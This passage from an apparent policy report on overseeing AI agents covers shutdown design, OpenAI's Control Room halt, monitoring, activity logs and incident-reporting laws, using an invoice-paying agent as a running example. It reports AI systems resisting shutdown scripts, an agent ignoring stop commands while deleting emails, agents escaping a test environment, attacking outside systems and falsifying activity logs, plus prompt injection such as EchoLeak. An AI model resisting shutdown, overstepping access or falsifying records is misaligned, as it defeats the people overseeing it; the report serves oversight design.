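A more direct method is to plant known errors in an agent's output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends doing this and responding to missed errors with a break, a change of staff or retraining. Checking 20 planted false payments a month would take the clerk in Setting B another 40 minutes. A clerk who catches 90% of errors would find about 18 of them and one who catches 60% about 12, so one month would usually be enough to tell the two apart. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the system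 must block them even if the clerk approves them.

### What it takes to stop an agent

Approval only helps with mistakes that a person can recognise in advance. For other mistakes, Shavit and colleagues suggest that deployers might have to ensure that the user can always start a graceful shutdown, either of the whole agent or of one kind of action. For example, withdrawing the agent's access to financial credentials would stop its payments but let its other work continue.

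Shutting down an agent halfway through a task can cause problems. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting of five people and has invited two when someone turns it off. They propose that agents always prepare a fallback beforehand, such as a script that would tell the two guests that the meeting may not happen. The script would also help if the agent crashed. They expect fallbacks to become harder to maintain as tasks become more complicated, and some might need a second agent to carry them out.

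The invoice agent's fallback can be simpler. If someone stops the agent after it has sent 60 of the day's 100 payments, it might send those 60 again when it restarts. The firm can prevent this by giving every payment a unique reference and having the bank refuse duplicates. It is better for the firm's staff to write this fallback than for the agent to write it, because the firm is most likely to need it when the agent is malfunctioning.

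Shutting down an agent should also stop any agents it has started. If the clerk stops only the invoice-reading agent in Setting C, the paying agent will keep working through its queue. The clerk should cut off the bank connection first, then cancel any payments the bank has accepted but not yet sent.

Shavit and colleagues also say that an agent should not be able to block or tamper with attempts to shut it down. They suggest designing agents to put graceful shutdown above all their other goals. That would help with an agent that works as intended, but it shouldn't be the only protection. For example, if the bank can withdraw the payment credential, the firm can stop payments without the agent's cooperation.

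More than one party should be able to stop an agent, since a user may be unable or unwilling to. The paper names the deployer and the operator of the data centre, and suggests that they could share responsibility for serious continuing harm that they could have stopped. To stop such harm, they would need to know roughly what each agent is doing, which threatens users' privacy. Letting more people stop an agent also creates more opportunities for someone to do so by mistake or to interfere with harmless work.

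### Why Level 5 keeps only an off-switch

On the five-role scale, the only control over a Level 5 agent is by definition an off-switch that ends all its activity. If the user could also refuse a payment (as an approver) or ask the agent to redo its work (as a consultant), the agent would be at Level 4 or Level 3, respectively.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* acknowledges that the risks of such an agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases. It suggests that one might be justified when the material is so complicated that a person's intervention would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment where its mistakes can't affect the outside world.

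The invoice agent in Setting C meets neither condition, because invoices are easy to understand and payments go to real suppliers. Saving the clerk's time is a good reason to leave small payments unreviewed, but not large ones. Unless the clerk's attention has almost completely lapsed, reviewing the large payments is worth far more than the 13 hours it takes.

A switch that ends everything may also stop more than the firm wants. The firm might prefer to stop payments while the first agent continues to read invoices, as the OpenAI white paper would allow. Strictly read, Level 5 doesn't permit the user this much control, but the firm has no reason to give up a useful safeguard to fit a definition. The paper leaves open how to design the switch and what information the user needs to decide when to press it.

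### When stopping does harm

Stopping a faulty agent is sometimes worse than letting it continue. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is malfunctioning but still helping in a life-threatening emergency. They argue that preparing for shutdown reduces the number of situations in which every option is bad.

More often, the harm comes from having nobody to take over. In another of their examples, a company's loan-approval chatbots normally fail 1% of the time, and a few employees handle the failures. If all the chatbots fail at once, those employees can't handle every application, and lending stops. The invoice firm has the same problem. If processing an invoice by hand took ten minutes, 100 invoices a day would take nearly 17 hours, which is more than two full-time employees could do. A manager who knows nobody is available to do that work may hesitate to press the switch.

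This gets worse over time, because employees who no longer process invoices forget how. Shavit and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, people might lose the ability to shut a system down because they have no workable alternative, as with the electric grid. A small firm can avoid this by having its staff process one day's invoices by hand every month or two.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI can halt the output of its research jobs within 35 seconds, using a central system it described in November 2026. The system tracks the jobs in which the company trains, tests and otherwise runs its models, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

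A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops a job. The job has to request each new piece of output from the model. Once a person or an automatic monitor marks the job for termination, the software that runs the model refuses the job's next request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns.

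This design is strong in one respect, because it doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. An agent can't continue planning without output from its model, even if it resists. But the design stops the agent abruptly. Refusing the next request doesn't reverse anything the agent has done, and a program the agent has already started could keep running. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking its public products offline, so a customer such as the invoice firm still needs its own switch.

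In 35 seconds, the invoice agent could send another 35 payments at a rate of one a second, worth about $43,000 on average. But in a real incident, most of the delay is likely to come before anyone orders a shutdown. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had been using a shared message board for more than two days before the attack began. A faster switch would have made little difference during that time unless someone had noticed the messages.

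### Whether agents stop when told

Control Room has good reason to avoid relying on cooperation. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer before they had finished. Several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled or got around the script, in some cases despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Training that rewards finishing tasks could produce this behaviour even if the models had no wish to survive. Those models are now old and the tests were artificial, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a current agent would interfere with a shutdown in ordinary work.

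At least one such failure has happened outside a laboratory. Yan describes a safety researcher whose two safeguards on an open-source agent were both instructions to the model. She told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

The invoice firm should therefore first ask the agent to finish its current payment and stop, then withdraw its bank credential after a few seconds whether or not it has stopped. The firm should also rehearse this with a dummy bank by stopping the agent halfway through a payment run and checking that no further payments arrive.

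## Activity logs, monitoring and agent identifiers

A firm can stop a faulty agent only if somebody notices the fault. Chan and colleagues use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and they assess three ways to get it. An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's outputs or requests showing that an agent, or which agent, is acting. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions automatically as they happen. An activity log is a stored record of the agent's inputs, actions and outputs. Chan and colleagues set out options for each measure and call for more research before anyone makes them compulsory.

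### Identifiers and agent cards

Designers of an identifier must choose which outputs will carry it. An image can carry a watermark, though a hostile user may be able to remove it easily. A request to another company's software can carry a line of text in its header, the part that describes the request. Chan and colleagues suggest that it matters most to mark significant outputs, such as purchases or requests for a lot of computing power. The invoice agent should therefore mark its payment requests but needn't mark its internal notes.

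The designer also has to decide who can see the mark. For a payment, that could be the bank, the supplier or both. The bank needs it to apply different limits to the agent and the clerk, which it can't do if the agent uses the clerk's login. Suppliers need it less, and a fraudster who saw it would learn that software reads the firm's invoices and might hide instructions in one. The firm could show the mark only to the bank and give suppliers the name of a person to contact about errors.

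Some identifiers show only that an agent acted, which is enough to count agents or to tell people they aren't dealing with a human. An investigator usually needs to know which agent acted. Chan and colleagues expect that identifiers for individual agents may need cryptographic protection, because one agent could otherwise use another's.

An identifier can also come with an "agent card". The card can describe the underlying system, including its test results and past incidents. It can record the goal, tools and permissions of this particular copy of the agent, and whether a person or another agent started it. It can also name the user, the developers and the compute provider. A bank could refuse payments from an agent whose card shows no security test. If someone complained about a payment, a regulator could use the card to find the deployer and ask them to investigate or shut down the agent.

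The information is useful only if it is correct. If the invoice firm moved from Setting B to Setting C without updating its agent's card, the bank would still believe that a clerk approved the large payments. Longer cards also take more work to check and disclose more about the firm, so Chan and colleagues suggest requiring more detail for riskier activities.

### Who identifies their agents

Few products identified themselves clearly at the end of 2025. The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of 30 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven published both a stable user-agent string, the text that tells a website which program is visiting, and the IP addresses needed to verify it. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser and residential or local IP addresses, which made their traffic look human. ChatGPT Agent was the only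 product to sign its requests cryptographically, which let websites check them against a published key.

Some products may identify themselves without documenting it, but a website can't verify an undocumented identifier.

Developers also have a commercial reason to leave out identifiers, because websites can use them to block agents. Perplexity argues that its assistant need not follow websites' instructions for automated visitors when it fetches a page for a user, because it is working as a human assistant would. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent. Voluntary identifiers are therefore unlikely to become common unless websites offer identified agents something in return, such as more reliable access.

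China has begun to standardise agent identity. Its market regulator released a national standard for connecting agents on 26 June 2026, according to *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). The standard's seven parts cover matters such as how to assign identity codes, and the state broadcaster CCTV describes a unified identity system for all agents. With a common format, a bank could check agents from many companies in the same way. The standard is also meant to help enterprises build agents more cheaply from standard components.

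China has both compulsory and voluntary national standards, and Cao doesn't report which kind this is, so it's unclear whether Chinese agents must carry an identity code. A unified system could also make it easier for the state to link the actions of many different agents to the people who use them.

### What real-time monitoring can catch

A real-time monitor can check an action, allow or stop it, and then discard the data. Chan and colleagues compare this to a filter in a messaging application that deletes a harmful message without keeping a copy of the conversation. Discarding the data matters to business customers who don't want an AI company to store their confidential material. However, "no logging" may still mean brief storage. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours at the time of the paper.

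Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a ban on a certain tool, a usage cap or a limit on sharing sensitive data. It can also flag unusual behaviour, or an agent that is gaining a lot of influence, for example by starting many other agents. The deployer could then pause the activity until the user confirms it, as banks do when they suspect fraud. A monitor that combines information about several agents may notice a problem that would not be visible from any one of them. For instance, prices that rise and fall together can be a sign of collusion.

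A monitor can't catch a problem that nobody could recognise at the time. A hiring agent's bias may become clear only after many decisions, and a false invoice for a normal amount may look genuine until someone finds that the goods never arrived.

A monitor that judges each step separately can also miss a harmful sequence, such as reading confidential records and then sending an email. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a monitor that keeps a few labels and counters for each task, such as the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. Before each step, the monitor checks the proposed action against them and allows, pauses or blocks it. This requires storing some information about the task, but it exposes much less than a full log does.

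The paper proposes a design but reports no experiments, so it is not evidence that the method works. Two of its three authors are affiliated with a company that is developing such a system. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can write and run code may be able to take actions that the monitor cannot observe.

### Monitoring rules for the invoice agent

A monitor for the invoice agent can check whether an invoice number has appeared before and, as in the earlier test, whether a payment is more than three times the supplier's average. Both checks can work in every setting, but the response to a flagged payment should be stronger when no clerk is reviewing it.

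| Setting | When a payment fails a check | If the monitor stops working |
|---|---|---|
| A: clerk approves every payment | Show the clerk a warning beside the draft | The clerk continues without warnings |
| B: clerk approves payments above $1,000 | Hold a small payment for the clerk; show a warning beside a large one | Small payments wait; the clerk continues with large ones |
| C: nobody approves payments | Set the bill aside unpaid; if this happens five times in a day, withdraw the agent's bank credential | All payments stop |

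The limit of five in Setting C is meant to catch a sudden fault, such as an agent misreading one supplier's new invoice layout. Suppose the checks flag half of the agent's errors and mistakenly flag 1 in 100 correct payments. On an average day they would flag slightly more than one payment, and the limit would stop the agent by chance about twice a year. A limit of three would stop the agent about every eight working days, and staff would soon be tempted to remove the limit.

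These figures are assumptions, so the firm should test the checks on past payments. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that organisations first run new rules without enforcing them, to see what the rules would have stopped.

### The cost of a second model

Simple rules cost almost nothing to run, but they can miss problems that a second AI model might detect, such as an invoice for a service the firm has never used. However, having a second model of equal size check everything can double the running cost.

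For the invoice agent, a second model could still be worth the cost. If the agent's model costs 10 cents an invoice, or $200 a month, a second model at the same price would pay for itself in Setting C by preventing less than 2% of the $12,400 in monthly errors. Wrongly flagging 1 payment in 100 would add about 40 minutes of staff time. For an agent that answers millions of trivial questions, a second model would double the cost and prevent very little harm.

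A monitor may fail on the same input as the agent it checks, especially if both use the same model. For example, an instruction hidden in an invoice may mislead both. A test on ordinary errors would then overstate the monitor's reliability. Using a different model may help, but it is probably better to give the monitor different information too. A check that compares the proposed payment with the supplier's past payments never reads the invoice, so text in the invoice can't influence it directly.

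### What to record

Monitoring may stop an error, while a log helps people find out afterwards what caused it. Chan and colleagues describe logs that range from summaries or samples of an agent's activity to a complete record. These logs can include messages from users, tool calls and their responses, and changes to the agent's memory. A more detailed log is more useful to investigators, but more expensive to analyse and more intrusive.

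Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a detailed format for logs of coding agents. The format gives each session a number and can record which session started it. It can also distinguish the model requested from the model used, which would matter if a provider had switched to a newer version without saying so. Each tool call gets one entry for the request and another for the result. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software company, and do not report how the system performs in use.

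The invoice firm could adapt some of these fields. The table shows which to record in each setting.

| Field | Settings | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Payment reference, supplier, amount and time | A, B, C | Which payment went wrong, and whether the bank's records agree |
| The original invoice and the figures the agent read from it | A, B, C | Whether the agent misread the invoice or the invoice was wrong |
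| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | A, B, C | Whether the errors began after a change |
| The approver, their decision, the time they took and what they saw | A; B above $1,000 | Whether the clerk could have caught the error |
| The approval rule in force and the supplier's total for the month | B, C | Why nobody reviewed the payment, and whether the agent split a bill |
| The credential used and the bank's reply | B, C | Who authorised the agent to pay, and whether the money left |
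| The monitor's version and result | B, C | Whether the monitor missed the error or wasn't running |
| A session number for each agent, and the session that started it | C | Which agent acted, and whether it started others |
| The exact message from the first agent to the second | C | Whether the error arose in reading the invoice or in paying it |

Suppose the firm in Setting C orders $5,000 of goods, but the supplier delivers and bills for only $500 of them. The agents pay the full $5,000, and the accounting software allows it because the payment matches the order. The payment would look correct in a log that recorded only payments. If the log also shows that the first agent read $500 and passed on $500, the investigator knows that the second agent took the wrong amount from the order. The firm can then correct the second agent instead of replacing the one that reads invoices.

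Using several agents makes this reconstruction harder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that investigators have to combine logs from different agents, clocks and organisations to find out who authorised an action and why. If the paying agent's clock were five minutes slow, its log could show a payment before the first agent had read the invoice. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a similar problem at a regulated financial business, where no agent framework produced, without extra work, the record legally required to explain an adverse decision such as a refusal of credit. The solution was to focus on recording messages between agents rather than calls to the model.

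A firm that buys an agent may not be able to get such a log. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 products offered detailed records of an agent's actions. Another six summarized the agent's reasoning but did not offer detailed records of its tool use. The invoice firm should therefore ask about logs before it buys, especially if it plans to use Setting C.

### Keeping the log honest

OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their activity during the July incident, so a firm shouldn't let an agent edit its own log. A separate program should write the log and store it where the agent has no access.

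Kainan and Hershman also propose a digital signature, which shows whether anyone has changed a record since it was signed. But a signature doesn't show that the record was true or complete when it was signed, and it doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the record. The invoice firm can find some of these problems by comparing its log with the bank's statement every month. If the statement shows 2,000 payments and the log has 1,997, three records are missing.

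How long the firm should keep the log depends on how long problems take to appear. A supplier may complain about a missing payment within weeks, while an auditor might not notice a pattern of small overpayments until after the end of the year. Chan and colleagues note that logs may have to outlast the agent, because its effects may be delayed or the user may start another agent with the same goal and memory. In the second case, an investigator might need to treat the two agents' logs as one.

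### Who can see what an agent does

The bank's statement is a useful check because no single party has a complete and independent view. A deployer that runs an agent can see all its inputs and outputs, so it can add identifiers, monitor actions and keep logs, but it can also conceal its own mistakes. A tool provider, such as the bank, sees only the requests it receives, but neither the agent nor the deployer controls its records. Compute providers can see that a customer is using a lot of hardware but may not know what for, and learning more would mean inspecting the customer's work.

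These other parties matter more when users run agents themselves. Someone can download a model, add tools and run the result on rented hardware or an office computer, with no deployer to monitor it. Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers could identify large deployments and ask users to prove they have visibility measures in place. Checking only large deployments would miss an invoice agent on one office computer, even though that agent might do a lot of damage.

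The bank could notice that agent and refuse its payments unless it carried a trusted identifier. This gives tool providers considerable power to enforce visibility, but only over agents that use the connections designed for software. An agent can also log in to a website and click through it as a person would. Browser Use, one of the products in the Index, advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". For high-risk actions, a bank could ask for proof of identity, though a capable agent might forge or steal the documents.

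Refusing unidentified agents could also harm honest users. If only a few large deployers could issue trusted identifiers, people would have to use those companies' agents, even if the companies logged far too much or their agents worked badly in the user's language. Chan and colleagues propose free tools that let anyone add an identifier to an agent, with independent bodies to certify it. Their proposal follows the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for riskier services or for larger businesses.

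They also suggest letting courts or regulators consider visibility measures when deciding a user's liability. This would give users who run their own agents a reason to keep logs without shutting out everyone who doesn't. These measures would do little to stop criminals, who could leave out the identifier and keep no log, so services with serious risks would still need to refuse unidentified agents.

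### Privacy

If people use agents for much of their work and private life, records of what the agents do will also reveal what those people do. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than humans, because their activity passes through a few deployers. A government or company could abuse this. Even the invoice log would contain suppliers' bank details and show how fast the clerk works, and a manager could use that information for purposes unrelated to payment errors.

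One answer is to vary how much detail people can see in the log and how many records they can open. A regulator studying error rates may need only totals, while a researcher could get individual records without names. An investigator who needs names might have to give a compelling reason for each set of records, and perhaps get an independent person's approval. Chan and colleagues also mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data.

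Aggregation protects people better than removing names. The supplier, date and amount of a payment might identify a self-employed plumber even without the plumber's name. Totals can also reveal individuals when a group is small, so Chan and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to hide any one person's contribution.

Kaptein and colleagues propose a two-tier log. Many people could see a basic record of what the agent did and which rules applied, but only incident investigators could see the full inputs and outputs. The invoice firm could give its auditor access to the first tier and require the finance manager's permission to open original invoices or look at an individual clerk's decisions.

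Deleting records quickly is the simplest protection, but it makes delayed harm harder to investigate. As a compromise, the firm might use the two tiers to delete the agent's prompts and working notes after six months and keep the basic payment records until the annual audit is complete. It would lose some evidence about old errors but still know which payments went out and which rules allowed them.

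### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems will have to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help to identify risks and major unplanned changes, and support monitoring once the system is in use. Article 19, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page, requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. A provider is, roughly, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Kainan and Hershman note that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers.

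These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, the date given in some papers from earlier in the year. But an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, and National Law Review reports that it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

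Commentators disagree about how many agents the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will cover. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that most agents fall outside them, because the Act's list of high-risk uses has no category for agents. Help Net Security, in *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, tells developers that "Your agent is probably high-risk".

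Both generalise too much, because the Act classifies systems largely by their purpose. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk even though the list doesn't mention agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies common types of agent this way. For example, an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk if it is also used to judge creditworthiness. Chu may still be right that most agents fall outside the rules, since many write code or do routine office work.

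It is also unclear how much of a high-risk agent's activity the log must cover. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* treats Article 12 as a legal duty to make actions auditable. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* emphasises that the Act prescribes outcomes, such as traceability, rather than particular designs. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. For other systems, it requires logging of events relevant to the article's stated purposes. A recruitment agent that rejects applicants by itself would almost certainly have to record the rejections, because nobody could identify the risks otherwise. It is much less clear that the agent would have to record every search it made along the way.

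Even a complete record of an agent's actions may not be enough to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that, where people and AI work together, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more cautiously that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty but still fail to support the human oversight that Article 14 requires. The second reading seems closer to the text, since the Act deals with logging and oversight in separate articles. Technical standards may settle some of these questions, but Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the standard on logging and oversight was still a draft, and that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early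 2026.

The Act's logging rules are a poor fit for agents that people run for themselves. *Right to History* (2026) argues that Article 12 is implicitly written for systems with a central provider, whereas on a personal computer only the user controls the log. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so they would have no duty as deployers to keep logs.

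For the invoice firm, paying suppliers would not trigger Article 12 in any of the three settings. If the firm also used the agent to assess whether individual customers were creditworthy, the logging duty would generally apply in Setting A as well as Setting C. Autonomy might matter in borderline cases, because the Act can exempt a system that doesn't materially influence a decision, such as one that only collects documents for the clerk. The EU's data protection law already covers the personal data in the firm's log, so the firm needs a good reason for everything it keeps.

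## Reporting incidents

A log can show a firm what its own agent did, but other firms that run the same software won't learn about an incident unless someone reports it. A reporting rule has to specify which events count, who must report them and to whom, how quickly, with what evidence, and who may read the reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

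Suppose a dishonest supplier sends the invoice firm 300 invoices one evening for goods it never delivered. Each is for $600, a normal amount for that supplier, and matches a genuine order. In Setting C the agents pay them all overnight. The total of $180,000 is just under the daily cap of $186,000 and more than the agent's ordinary errors cost in a year. The monitor flags nothing, because it checks for repeated invoice numbers and unusual amounts.

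### Incidents and near misses

Most definitions of an AI incident depend on harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definition, which covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard.

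The 300 payments are an incident under this definition. If the bank had refused them, they would have been a hazard, or what aviation calls a near miss. Either way, the firm would have learned that its agents never check whether goods have arrived. That is a good reason to collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, as aviation, healthcare and heavy industry do.

The OECD definition is too broad to use alone as a reporting rule, since it arguably covers each of the ten wrong payments the agent makes in an ordinary month. Lawmakers therefore add a severity threshold.

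### Working out the cause

Aviation investigators classify the causes of an accident at four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions behind it, the supervision and the organisation. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to agents and distinguish three kinds of cause. System factors are choices made in development, such as the training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in a particular deployment. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act. The term "cognitive error" describes visible flaws in behaviour and doesn't assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

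A single incident usually has causes of more than one kind. The table applies the framework to the 300 invoices.

| Kind of cause | What may have gone wrong | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The software compares invoices with orders but not with deliveries | The scaffolding code, its change log and the system prompts |
| Contextual factors | The supplier lied, and the agents had no access to delivery records | The invoices and a list of the agents' tools |
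| Cognitive errors | The paying agent treated a matching order as proof of delivery | The model's written reasoning and its payment requests |

The categories are useful mainly because they point to different repairs. The developer can add a delivery check to the software, and the firm can give the agents access to its warehouse records. A model's written reasoning should be read with some caution, since it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

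Public information often lacks the detail needed for this kind of analysis. In 2025, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public notices whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Public incident databases have the same problem because they rely on news stories and voluntary submissions.

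### What to report and what to keep

Under the framework, developers and deployers would by default report the exact version of the model and system, the settings needed to reproduce the incident, a description of each tool, and a log with the sensitive parts removed. For investigators, they would keep the full logs of every component, training documentation, change logs, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. After a severe incident, investigators might also need secure access to the model itself to rerun the events.

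This keeps most private data out of the reports, but it works only if the data still exist when an investigator asks for them. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers no storage. If the invoice firm noticed the missing goods at a stocktake three months later, the model's developer might have nothing left to share. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

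*AIR* (2026) proposes a system that automatically detects an incident, contains it, restores the environment where possible and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. The researchers tried it on coding, computer-use and embodied agents, and judged by hand whether each response had worked. They reported robust results for the coding agent, but had to exclude irreversible incidents from the measure of repair. Automatic containment would help the invoice firm, but the firm should save a copy of the system before any automatic repair changes the evidence.

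### The duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers". These are companies or people that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
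- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
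- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has been harmed. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include any of the logs or tool information that Ezell and colleagues recommend.

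New York's RAISE Act has almost the same definitions as California's law but a much shorter deadline. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives the developer 72 hours to report an incident after it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The governor had proposed California's 15 days and a duty limited to definite incidents, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The "reasonable belief" wording may matter more than the shorter deadline, because a California developer that suspects deception could argue during a long investigation that it hasn't yet discovered an incident.

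The EU's rule instead covers providers of high-risk AI systems, who must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The definition of a serious incident on the Commission's *Article 3* page includes a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

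| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Usually a national market surveillance authority |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of awareness |
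| Shorter deadline | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same as California | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Not set in Article 73 |
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | See below |

The 24-hour reports go to the police or another suitable authority. The state penalties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report but face no fine under these provisions if they don't. The AI Act's penalties come from a separate chapter of the Act and from national law.

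A provider that reports an incident under Article 73 must also investigate it. Until the provider has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files among the alterations to consider. Even a successful automatic repair like AIR's could therefore cause legal trouble for a provider.

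artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the article took effect. But the postponement to December 2027 also covers the rules for classifying stand-alone systems as high-risk, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Until then, Article 73 probably has little practical effect on such systems.

### How little autonomy matters

An agent's level of autonomy doesn't change the deadline, the contents of the report or the penalty under any of these laws. California and New York base the duty to report on the computing power used in training and on the kind of harm, and base the penalty on revenue. The EU bases the duty on the system's purpose and the harm.

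One part of the two state definitions does refer to human oversight. Under it, a cyberattack or a crime such as theft can create a catastrophic risk only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A developer could therefore argue that an attack didn't count because an employee had approved each step. It is unclear from the statutes whether approval is meaningful when the person giving it hasn't read what they are approving.

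In the EU, keeping a person involved doesn't remove the duty to report. The European Commission's draft covers indirect harm, such as when a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis by relying on a system's wrong analysis of a scan. The draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, so a provider might try to blame a careless approver. But people often approve the wrong thing in experiments, so it is hard to call that kind of carelessness unexpected.

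Greater autonomy is also likely to make reports due later, because the deadlines run from when somebody discovers or becomes aware of an incident, and that takes longer if nobody is watching the agent. Anthropic, for example, found one of its 2026 incidents about seven months after it happened. A company that reported such an incident within days of discovering it could still be on time under any of the three laws. Lawmakers could address this by also requiring deployers to review their logs at set intervals, with shorter intervals for agents that run without approval.

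### The 300 false invoices

The invoice firm doesn't have to report the incident under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. The company that developed the underlying model may be a frontier developer, but the $180,000 loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. If the same trick worked on 6,000 such firms in one night, the total loss would exceed $1 billion, but the developer might still have nothing to report, because the agents would have paid a thief without stealing anything or evading anyone's control.

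Article 73 doesn't apply either, since paying suppliers is not a high-risk use. If the firm's system were high-risk because it also judged customers' creditworthiness, the loss would still be hard to classify. Under the European Commission's draft, damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price, which money doesn't have.

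None of the three laws requires a report about the invoices, whichever setting the firm uses. The firm has its own reasons to call the bank quickly, but other customers with the same agent software get no warning, although the supplier could try the same fraud on them the next night. A firm that buys an agent could at least ask for a contract that requires the vendor to pass on warnings from other customers.

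### A break-in during a test

In the other case, a frontier developer's agent enters an outside company's system during a test, as happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The two state laws clearly cover the developer, but a break-in that exposes or deletes data usually causes no death or injury and far less than $1 billion in damage, so the deception clause is generally the only one that could apply.

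Anthropic's incidents probably fall outside that clause, because the models had no barrier to subvert. OpenAI's agents came closer to meeting it, because they got out of an isolated environment and falsified some records of their activity. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception may not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking. The behaviour must also have shown a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did.

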